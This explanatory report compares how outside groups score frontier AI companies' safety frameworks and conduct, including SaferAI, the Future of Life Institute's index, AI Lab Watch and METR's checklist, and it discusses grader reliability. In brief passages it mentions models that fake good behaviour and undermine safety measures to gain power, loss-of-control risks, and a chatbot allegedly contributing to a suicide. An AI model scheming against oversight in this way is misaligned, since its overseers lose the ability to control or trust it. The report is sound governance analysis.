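The scores are low, with a median of 18% in the March 2026 revision, whose figures differ slightly from those of the first version. They range from 8% to 34%, and eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less.

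Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. A company that adopted all the practices behind these scores would get 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
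| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |

The detailed scores show that an outsider couldn't do the calculation in the example about hackers for any of the twelve companies, even roughly. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company gave probabilities or severities for its scenarios. Most capability thresholds depended on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and most companies had no plan to track changes in the outside world, such as more capable attackers. No company stated its risk tolerance as a severity together with a probability.

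Companies were much more likely to describe how they make decisions than who could challenge those decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on when development or deployment may go ahead, but eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only G42 clearly had a risk committee at management level. Within risk treatment, measures against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6%. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

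The peer ceiling shows that at least one company was willing to put each practice in writing, but not that one company could do all of them at once or that they would work as well elsewhere. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies under less pressure to carry them out.

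### Unadopted or not yet invented?

The gaps suggest to Stelling and colleagues that governance has an adoption problem and risk analysis has an innovation problem. Governance has the highest ceiling and the largest gap. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Some AI companies have copied parts of this, but most haven't or haven't said so. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap. Even the best companies do badly at it, possibly because the methods don't exist yet.

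*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from SaferAI, supports the second half of this. It isn't independent evidence, because two of its authors also worked on the model by Campos and colleagues that underlies the grades. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found open questions about almost every part of a risk model, including its structure, its scope, how to combine evidence and how to validate the result. Companies therefore have no settled best practice in risk analysis to adopt. The paper compared two leading proposals. One estimates risk from scenarios, much like the example above. The other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a map of which factors influence which others and how strongly.

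But the distinction is less clear within each dimension. Several missing parts of risk analysis require no new science. A company could describe how it chose its risk tolerance and whom it consulted, but almost none did. It could also set a numerical target for its filters, since it can already hire people to attack them and count how often the attacks succeed, though it can't yet show that a particular target, such as 90%, is the right one. Companies may have a reason to omit figures they could supply, because detailed commitments can expose them to legal liability.

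Risk identification also has an adoption problem. Companies score close to zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, although Stelling and colleagues point out that methods for open-ended red teaming exist. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but the later version dropped this effort. In risk treatment, by contrast, the measures against loss of control look like an innovation problem.

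Governance scores may be low partly because companies leave existing oversight out of their frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon are large listed companies with long-established boards and auditors, but they score only slightly above the median. They may have committees that they don't mention in a framework about frontier AI, or they may not have extended those committees' work to cover it. A company with the first problem only needs to edit its framework, while one with the second has to change how it works.

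### Are the percentages levels of maturity?

People often describe scores like these as measures of how mature a company's risk management is. In a true maturity model, the levels describe how established a process is. For example, at the lowest level, an engineer tests models for hacking ability irregularly. Higher up, one team runs the tests the same way for every release, and then the whole company follows a written procedure. Above that, the company measures how well its tests predict real misuse, and at the top it uses those measurements to improve the tests.

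Maturity models are common in cybersecurity and software development. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and Madhavan (2024) laid the groundwork for one based on NIST's AI framework, so that companies could evaluate their own AI risk management and plan the next stage. A company needs to know which level it is on, and its own staff are usually best placed to judge.

SaferAI borrows some of this language for its scale. To get 90%, a framework must describe an implementation that "appears complete, robust, and mature". But the scorers read only the framework, so a company could get 90% for an excellent written procedure that nobody had yet followed, while a maturity model would still place that company near the bottom.

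Unlike a weighted average, a maturity model usually requires a process to meet one level before it reaches the next. Averaging also makes the size of the gaps between grades matter. A company gains 25 points on a criterion by moving from 25% to 50%, but only 10 by mentioning a neglected subject for the first time. The first improvement may be worth two and a half times as much, but the grade descriptions don't establish that.

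SaferAI's earlier ratings were closer to levels. In October 2024, according to TIME, it gave six companies scores out of 5 and labels from "very weak" to "moderate". Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* counted only scores above 4 as "strong" risk management and found every company far below that. By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to 65 criteria and the percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute still summed up the results as "weak to very weak". A company's 2 out of 5 in 2024 can't be compared with its 40% in a later edition, because both the scale and the documents under review have changed.

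The percentages are best read as a measure of how fully a framework documents the practices expected in established risk management. A score of 18% doesn't mean a company has done 18% of the work of making its models safe.

### Borrowing from reactors and aircraft

One argument for using other industries' standards is that those industries began managing risk much earlier. Nuclear engineers, for example, use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each branch to estimate how likely the disaster is and which repair would reduce the risk most.

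In aviation, for example, a tolerance gives designers a specific target. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

AI companies had mostly written their policies without referring to this literature, and Campos and colleagues criticize them for departing from its norms without clear justification. They are especially worried about the lack of a defined risk tolerance, because without one, each new model can be a little more dangerous than the last, and have slightly less adequate safeguards, without the company ever breaking its own rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) also compares frontier frameworks with risk management standards, to recommend what future frontier AI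 standards should look like.

The obvious objection is that aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from decades of accident investigations, and their engineers have long records of how often engines, pumps and valves fail. Frontier AI has no such history of catastrophes. A company that copies the diagrams without the data might produce a very precise number that means very little, and a grader who rewards that number would make things worse.

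SaferAI replies that its benchmark is deliberately aspirational. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural for such a young field. They want to show how far the frameworks are from what regulators and investors might expect of a high-risk industry, and they use the peer ceiling to argue that companies could do much better without waiting for new methods. They also accept that managing AI risk well may require approaches nobody has developed yet.

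This is a good answer for governance. An internal auditor who reports to the board and a risk officer who is not responsible for launching products are useful whether or not there has been a disaster. It is less convincing for risk analysis. Nuclear engineers also have few meltdowns to learn from, but they can estimate the risk from the observed failure rates of individual parts. A filter on a language model is different because attackers adapt to it. It might stop 90% of attacks in March but only half in April, after somebody posts a new trick online.

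Campos and colleagues make some allowance for these differences. They ask for monitoring throughout because a model could cause harm during training, whereas an aircraft endangers passengers only once it flies. They let companies describe harms in words while numerical estimates are poor, and where accident records are missing they use expert judgement, which remains largely untested against events. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress will require independent evaluation, wider disclosure and institutions that keep risk models up to date, roughly as aviation authorities do with their accident records.

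## How do indices built on domains of company practice work?

GovAI's rubric and SaferAI's criteria assess a company's safety framework, whereas an index grades the company on several areas of its conduct, only one of which is the framework. People may therefore mistake a company's overall index grade for a grade of its framework.

The main example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, now publishes the index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States and Britain; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France.

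### Six domains and their evidence

The index has 37 indicators in six domains, and each domain calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers grade | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests the company has actually run on its flagship model | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Mostly observed outcomes | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
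| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published text | SaferAI's four components |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities | Plans for keeping control, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers | Public benefit status, reporting channels, past retaliation |
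| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and public positions | Published system prompts, signing the EU Code of Practice, lobbying |

If a company's framework promises to test whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon, reviewers look for the promise under the safety frameworks domain and for the test under risk assessment. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the evidence includes attempts by nine biologists and two chemists to get dangerous help from the model. For DeepSeek's V4, the entry on biological and chemical risk reads "Not Mentioned". Looking for both the promise and the test comes fairly close to checking whether a company kept to its own framework, although none of the 37 indicators specifically covers this.

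The current harms domain has the most numbers. One of its four benchmark indicators, Stanford's HELM Safety, combines five tests of how a model handles problems such as harmful requests and social bias. Average scores range from 0.67 for Mistral's model to 0.98 for Alibaba's, out of 1. Even these scores need interpretation. Google's Gemini has a score of 0.00 for accuracy on the bias test, and its average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is excluded. The zero is probably from a failed run, since guessing would score higher.

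The Future of Life Institute accepts that benchmarks provide only a minimum and miss some harms, such as wrongful deaths, self-harm and effects on education. This edition adds two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which fill part of the gap.

### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards (the technical reports that companies publish with their models), research papers, policies, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. The survey covers matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers.

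The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets that show what each company has done on each indicator. The sheets also quote relevant parts of the EU Code and American state laws. They summarise Chinese regulation as well, because a reviewer who looked only for voluntary policies could underrate Chinese companies. These companies make fewer voluntary promises, perhaps because regulators already tell them what to do.

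Seven outside experts on AI safety and governance grade the companies, although not every expert grades every domain. They give each company one letter per domain, from A+ to F, using a short description of what each letter means. In the safety frameworks domain, a B requires defined thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. A C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance.

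The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a grade mostly on thresholds and another mostly on who has the power to stop a release, and both would be following the instructions. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

After that the method is simple averaging. Each letter has a number: an A is 4.0, an A-minus 3.7, a B-plus 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Suppose three reviewers give a framework a B, a C-plus and a C-minus. These become 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7, so the domain score is 2.33, a C-plus. If the company scores 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 and 2.7 in the other five domains, its overall score is

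(2.33 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.17

which is a C. Each domain counts for one sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten.

The published overall letter grades are consistent with rounding scores down to the nearest grade, so a small change in score can look bigger than it is. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, and its letter grade fell from C-plus to C.

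Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so a domain grade of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes a score and its reasons for every criterion.

This makes it hard to tell how much the choice of reviewers affects the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share its concerns. People who study a danger often worry about it, so their concern doesn't make their grades wrong. But a panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given higher grades for existential safety, and readers can't check this from averages.

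### SaferAI's breakdown inside the index

The safety frameworks domain uses the four components of SaferAI's scheme, described in the previous section, as its indicators. SaferAI also supplied the evidence for this domain. But the Future of Life Institute had its own panel do the scoring, so SaferAI's percentages aren't used in any formula to calculate the grades.

The evidence sheets have changed between editions. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) set out weighted criteria with a percentage for each company, much as Stelling and colleagues do. The Summer 2026 sheets instead describe what each framework contains. Under the search for unknown risks, for example, reviewers could read that OpenAI mentions adversarial testing and bug bounties, while Anthropic specifies no pre-release measures for finding new kinds of risk. Reviewers then had to combine this with everything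 else about the framework into a single letter grade.

Combining scores into an overall grade loses a lot of detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave risk analysis a quarter of the framework score, and setting a risk tolerance 35% of that quarter. If reviewers had followed those weights exactly, risk tolerance would have counted for 0.35 × 0.25 × 1/6, or about 1.5%, of a company's overall grade. How the company chose its tolerance would have counted for about 0.3%. Reviewers were free to give either more weight, but a company could completely change its position on acceptable risk without much effect on its overall score.

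The panel's comments are more informative here than its letter grades. Reviewers noted the lack of numerical thresholds. They also pointed out that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks, and that xAI names no decision-maker. They criticised several leading companies for weakening their commitments to pause.

Four of the nine companies have no framework of their own. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have signed general safety commitments published by a Chinese state research institute, and Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that signing raised their scores, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which reviewers also credited for their dedicated safety teams, each received a D-minus, while DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

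The scale reserves an F for companies with no credible framework, so a strict reviewer would have failed all four. But the domain grade is an average, so a few generous reviewers can raise it. Three Ds and an F average 0.75, which is a D-minus. xAI, which does have a framework, got a D, only one step higher. A low grade in this domain can therefore mean a weak framework or none at all. The Seoul commitments are also an indicator under information sharing, so a company can get credit twice for signing them.

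### Existential safety at the bottom

Converting the published letters back into numbers gives a rough average for each domain across the nine companies.

| Domain | Best grade | Companies with an F | Rough average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 | 1.0 |
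| Existential safety | D+ | 6 | 0.4 |

Existential safety is the weakest domain by a wide margin. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three did better than the rest only because they have published more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. None of the nine companies had published a plan that quantified the chance of losing control of a model.

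Some reviewers also doubted the main technical approaches. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can't be the primary safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A company could therefore do a lot of the research this domain covers and still get a poor grade from a reviewer who thinks it is the wrong research.

Each domain has its own scale and partly different reviewers, so a D in one isn't strictly comparable to a D in another. Still, no company got above a D for existential safety in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) or in the edition before it.

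Nearly all the companies share a few gaps in the risk assessment domain. None had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people to cause harm, for the flagship model under review. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A framework's rules about testing before release may therefore do nothing about risks that arise earlier, during internal use.

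In the governance domain, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Their policies offer several ways to report concerns, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating those concerns.

### Stable domains, changing contents

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in late 2024, with six companies, six domains and seven reviewers. Every edition since has had six domains, and their names have stayed the same since at least Summer 2025. The indicators within them have changed more. The Winter 2025 edition had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers. The next edition kept all 35 indicators, added two on incidents and military use, and added Mistral to the companies covered. One reviewer joined and two left.

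These changes complicate comparisons over time. A company's grade for current harms could fall in 2026 because it behaved worse, or because reviewers could now see its military contracts and record of incidents. Changes in the review panel may also affect grades. Anthropic's grade for governance was A-minus in the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), then B-minus, then B. The Summer 2026 sheet repeats the Summer 2025 description of the company's legal structure, so the grade must have changed because of the evidence on whistleblowing or how reviewers judged the same facts. The published grades don't show which.

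### AI Lab Watch

One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, compiled a second index, AI Lab Watch. He chose its categories based on his main worry, that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The July 2025 version (AI Lab Watch, 2025) scored seven companies on actions that would reduce extreme risks.

| Category | Weight | What a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Find out whether its models have dangerous abilities |
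| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop users from causing catastrophes with its models |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect its models from the most capable attackers |
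| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information about incidents, risks and abilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous abilities appearing soon and safety being hard |

The weights reflect how important a category is for safety and how informative its criteria are. An important category can therefore have a low weight because it is hard to measure from outside. The weights are fixed and public, so readers can calculate, for instance, that nearly four fifths of Anthropic's 27% came from risk assessment and safety research.

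In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why there were so many numbers, he answered that they were still much better than nothing. The site describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". That description also fits most of the schemes in this field, including those with more reviewers.

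AI Lab Watch has no category for current harms or for safety frameworks, whereas the other index gives frameworks their own domain. A well-written framework might still raise a company's score for planning or risk assessment in AI Lab Watch, but only as evidence of what the company is preparing to do.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, so its scores predate the 2026 rewrites of several frameworks. The institute also uses his tracking of safety research in the existential safety domain of its own index, adding later papers and more companies. Because the two indices share some data, agreement between them on research is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

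### What domains bring into view, and what they blur

Some of the most useful evidence about a company would never appear in its framework. Reviewers noted lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot contributed to a user's suicide, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors. They also noted that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. A company may promise in its framework that staff can raise concerns safely, but such an agreement is a reason to doubt that they will.

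Lobbying can also indicate how committed a company is to safety. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing Senate Bill 53, California's law on frameworks. They described Google as largely uncooperative on policy, despite public warnings from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. A company might have good reasons to oppose a particular law. But if it supports safety commitments only while nobody can enforce them, outsiders should be less confident that it will keep them when they become expensive.

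In GovAI's terms, most of this evidence bears on adherence and assurance, and little of it shows whether the framework would be effective. Lawsuits over self-harm, for example, concern a danger that most frameworks don't cover, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes. A company could have a poor record on such harms and an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks, or the reverse.

The domains also overlap. SaferAI's governance component includes how a company treats staff who report problems and how much it discloses, so reviewers see this evidence under safety frameworks and again under governance or information sharing. A secretive company can lose marks in all three domains. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose and the institute can't verify their claims. It leaves out spending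 on security against theft for this reason, and it warns that the index may undervalue safety culture.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. This objection is partly valid for the indicator on fine-tuning, which rewards companies for preventing users from training the safeguards out of a model. A company that gives its model away can do little to prevent that. But other parts of the index favour openness. For example, the evidence listed under support for outside researchers includes the deep access that open models give them. Mistral could also publish a framework without closing its models.

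Plain averaging is a bigger problem for someone who mainly wants to know whether a framework is good. A company with an A for its framework and an F in the other five domains would score 0.67 overall, an F, while a company with no framework and an A in the other five would score 3.33, a B-plus.

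## Should a grader check for listed elements or judge how good they are?

GovAI's rubric, SaferAI's criteria and the Future of Life Institute's index all measure how well a company does something. An element checklist is simpler, because the grader only looks for each thing that a framework ought to contain, such as a capability threshold. With a graded rubric, the grader marks how well the framework meets a standard, for example whether that threshold would catch a dangerous model before release. California's Senate Bill 53 works partly like a checklist, since it lists topics that a company's framework must address.

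### Checklists in practice

METR's nine common elements can serve as a short checklist:

1. capability thresholds
2. security against theft of the model
3. safeguards on released models
4. conditions for halting deployment
5. conditions for halting development
6. tests that draw out a model's full ability
7. a timetable for testing
8. accountability
9. a plan for updating the framework

METR records which frameworks contain each element and quotes passages from them. It gives no scores, because its aim is to describe current practice.

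A checklist can identify the thinnest frameworks, but it can't tell the fuller ones apart. The six companies with all nine elements (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have SaferAI scores ranging from 18% for Microsoft to 34% for Anthropic. The two methods agree better at the bottom, where Cohere has the fewest elements (four) and the lowest score (8%).

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government paper, was a much longer list, with 42 practices in nine categories. The government released it on 27 October 2023, the same day that leading companies published their safety policies (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared six companies' policies with the list. For each practice, a team of fifteen gave a policy 2 points if it met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" did and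 0 if it did not, so the maximum score was 84.

Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had a frontier safety framework at the time, and most of the points that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost were for lacking one.

The middle mark in this review is hard to interpret. A 1 could mean that the company did half of what the government wanted, or that the grader couldn't tell. Some items also didn't distinguish between the companies. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers thought might mean its wording was too broad.

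Nate Soares judged each of the same policies as a whole in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He rated Google DeepMind's policy much worse than OpenAI's, although the 42-item review had scored it one percentage point higher. He gave a lot of weight to how seriously each company took the most extreme risks, which is hard to capture by awarding points for individual practices.

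A UC Berkeley assessment in April 2026 measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), it found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and it called for stronger documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of released models. The practices probably come from the university's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). eWEEK gives no scores for individual companies, so its account doesn't show how much they differed.

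Checklists are also useful for showing that a practice is feasible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* searched documents from over a dozen companies for passages relevant to a draft of the EU Code. It found passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures, which makes it harder for a company to object that a measure is unheard of. But the Initiative warns that its mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance, since a relevant sentence may fall well short of what the Code requires.

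### Grading quality, and SaferAI's position in between

GovAI's rubric, which uses grades from A to F, is a clear example of the graded approach. *Scaling AI Safely*, an earlier paper that Titus wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in 2024 in response to a NIST consultation, proposed nine criteria. It used them to discuss Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks without grading them.

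A grader could treat several of these criteria almost as a checklist. A framework should cover the full range of catastrophic risks, for example, and state the developer's acceptable level of risk as a likelihood and a severity. It should define its thresholds, describe its tests in detail and commit to particular safeguards in advance.

Another criterion is that the safeguards must address the risks. Titus calls this perhaps the most important aspect of a framework and the most difficult to evaluate, because no empirical studies had shown whether such safeguards prevent catastrophes. The paper concludes that both frameworks improved on the status quo but were underspecified and "insufficiently conservative". A grader using a checklist could have found some of the missing details, but not that the companies were too willing to take risks, which is a judgement about the content of their commitments.

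SaferAI's scheme combines the two approaches by giving each criterion a checklist but scoring it as a graded percentage. For example, under one criterion on risk tolerance, the scorer checks whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. The scorer then judges how fully the framework does this, scoring a firm "we will" higher than "we may consider".

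Even so, Stelling and colleagues list "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality" as a limitation. A company could score well for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. They say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. Their percentages are more informative than ticks because they distinguish a detailed promise from a passing mention, but they don't measure whether the detailed promise is a good one.

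### A threshold that triggers too late

Suppose experts believe that a model scoring 60 out of 100 on a laboratory test could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A company's framework requires strong safeguards once a model scores 90. The company releases a new model every six months, and the models score 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95.

The framework requires the safeguards only for the last model. The company therefore keeps its promise while offering dangerous models without the safeguards for 18 months, from the release of the model that scores 65 until the release of the one that scores 95.

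A grader using METR's list would record that the framework has a capability threshold. The threshold would probably score 2 on the 0-to-2 scale of Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, and SaferAI would probably give it a high score for being precise and measurable. The company might lose marks elsewhere because SaferAI also wants thresholds justified by a risk model, but even a mistaken justification could earn most of those marks if it were detailed.

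A graded rubric should fail this threshold. The threshold does badly on GovAI's credibility criterion, because nothing protects the public at scores between 60 and 90, and it also does badly on Titus's criterion on effective safeguards. But a grader who doesn't know that a score of 60 is dangerous sees a named test, a number and a consequence, and might well award a B.

Rewarding precision can even make the ranking worse. Suppose a rival requires safeguards once a model could "significantly help" an amateur. This vague wording would lose marks under most schemes, but cautious staff might interpret it as requiring safeguards once a model scores 60. A precise threshold is valuable because it helps establish whether the company kept its promise, but it may still be set at the wrong number.

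A good threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards. If scores rise by 20 points a year and strong security against theft takes nine months to build, the company has to start building it when scores reach 60 − 20 × 0.75 = 45 to have it ready at 60. GovAI's rubric would cover this under safety margins, but METR's nine elements don't include it.

A checklist also misses differences between actual thresholds. METR's table lists both OpenAI and Meta as having capability thresholds, but the passages METR quotes use different tests. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. As other tools improve, a new model adds less that is unique, so a threshold like Meta's could be reached later or never.

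### Do graders agree?

People often prefer checklists because they expect graders to agree more about whether something is present than about how good it is. No framework assessment appears to have published a rate of agreement between independent graders. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had at least two people assign and check every score but didn't report how often they differed. The available evidence therefore comes from related subjects.

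The closest comparison is a study of promises that companies made to the US government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They chose this format partly to reduce subjectivity, but their scorers agreed on only 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. One likely reason is that the indicators quote the original commitments word for word, and some of these are vague. For example, a scorer still has to use judgement to answer yes or no to whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

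In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time.

The checklist appears to do better, with 75.6% against 60%, but it is easier to agree by luck when there are only two possible answers. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

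kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters agree on 90% of items, but both pass nearly everything, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

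The companies in the White House study scored 53% on average. If two scorers each said yes about that often, they would agree by chance about half the time, so their kappa would be roughly 0.5. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale and got almost the same kappa, 0.53, which rises to 0.74 if near misses count as partial agreement. There is a good case for counting them, because ordinary kappa treats a one-point disagreement as just as bad as a four-point one, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out.

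The sample has only seven items, so changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. The studies also rated different things. Still, they provide little evidence that a checklist makes graders agree much more after correcting for chance.

Both methods have trouble with practices that are described but not backed by other evidence. In the security study, disagreements were concentrated where documents described a practice but assessors had no concrete evidence of it to inspect, such as an automatic check that enforced it. Graders of safety frameworks are likely to face the same problem, because frameworks consist almost entirely of descriptions. The assessors' rule was to give the lower score in ambiguous cases, which makes scores more consistent but penalises companies that do more than they can show.

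Graded judgements can also be very unreliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. They disagreed because they held different principles about what an AI system should do, not because they were careless. When one scored a response high, the others tended to score it low.

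Averaging experts' grades makes the result more stable. By the standard formula, the average of seven such experts would have a reliability of about 72%, and the Future of Life Institute's index has seven reviewers. But averaging doesn't resolve disagreements about principles. If half of a panel would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the other half only 1 in a million, their average grade may reflect a standard that no panelist holds.

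### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement between graders is a form of reliability. A score is valid if it measures what its reader wants to know, such as whether the framework would keep risks acceptable. A hundred graders could all confirm that the framework with a threshold of 90 has a capability threshold, and the public would learn nothing from their perfectly reliable answers about the 18 months of danger. A panel split between B and E would be less reliable but more useful, especially if the members who gave an E explained why.

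Perfect agreement between graders can also mean that an item is uninformative. If two graders pass every company, kappa is undefined, and their agreement doesn't show that they could tell a good framework from a bad one. METR found three of its nine elements in all twelve frameworks: safeguards on released models, accountability and a plan for updates. Graders would probably agree on these, but checking for them wouldn't help rank the frameworks.

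Nobody appears to have tested the validity of either approach. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could make companies substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Researchers could start to test that assumption without waiting for a catastrophe by checking whether companies with higher scores break fewer of their commitments or have safeguards that better withstand outside attackers.

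### Cost, expertise and advice

Checklists take much less work. METR's table required 108 decisions, nine for each of twelve frameworks, and most of them needed only careful reading. Alaga and colleagues would ideally survey more than 20 experts, who would have to give more than 1,680 grades to cover twelve frameworks on seven criteria. They admit that finding so many experts may be impossible. Delphi studies take even more coordination, and participants may drift towards the views of leading experts instead of the best arguments.

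Graders could first use a checklist to find what is missing, since an expert has little to judge if a threshold doesn't exist. Experts could then concentrate on the thresholds and safeguards, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Experts can also build their knowledge into a list. Most careful readers couldn't tell whether a score of 90 is too high, but they could check whether independent biologists have confirmed in writing that a model just below the threshold can't guide an amateur. This is still a yes-or-no item, and it would probably catch the bad threshold. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that the commitments themselves specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them. But each such question makes the list longer, and a company might look for biologists who are likely to agree with it.

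A checklist makes it clear to companies which elements they need to add. But a company told only to "add a capability threshold" could set one at 90 and pass, even if it should be no higher than 60. Graders who use a rubric can give more useful advice if they write down their reasons. A company learns more from an explanation of what the threshold should be and why than from a D or an unchecked box.

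### Writing for the grader, and practices nobody listed

A company that wants a good grade with little effort can use a published checklist as a template. Titus worried that developers would "check the boxes" instead of judging for themselves when a model had become dangerous, and that the boxes would quickly become obsolete. A company could satisfy most of METR's list with one paragraph per element. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to help their reputations.

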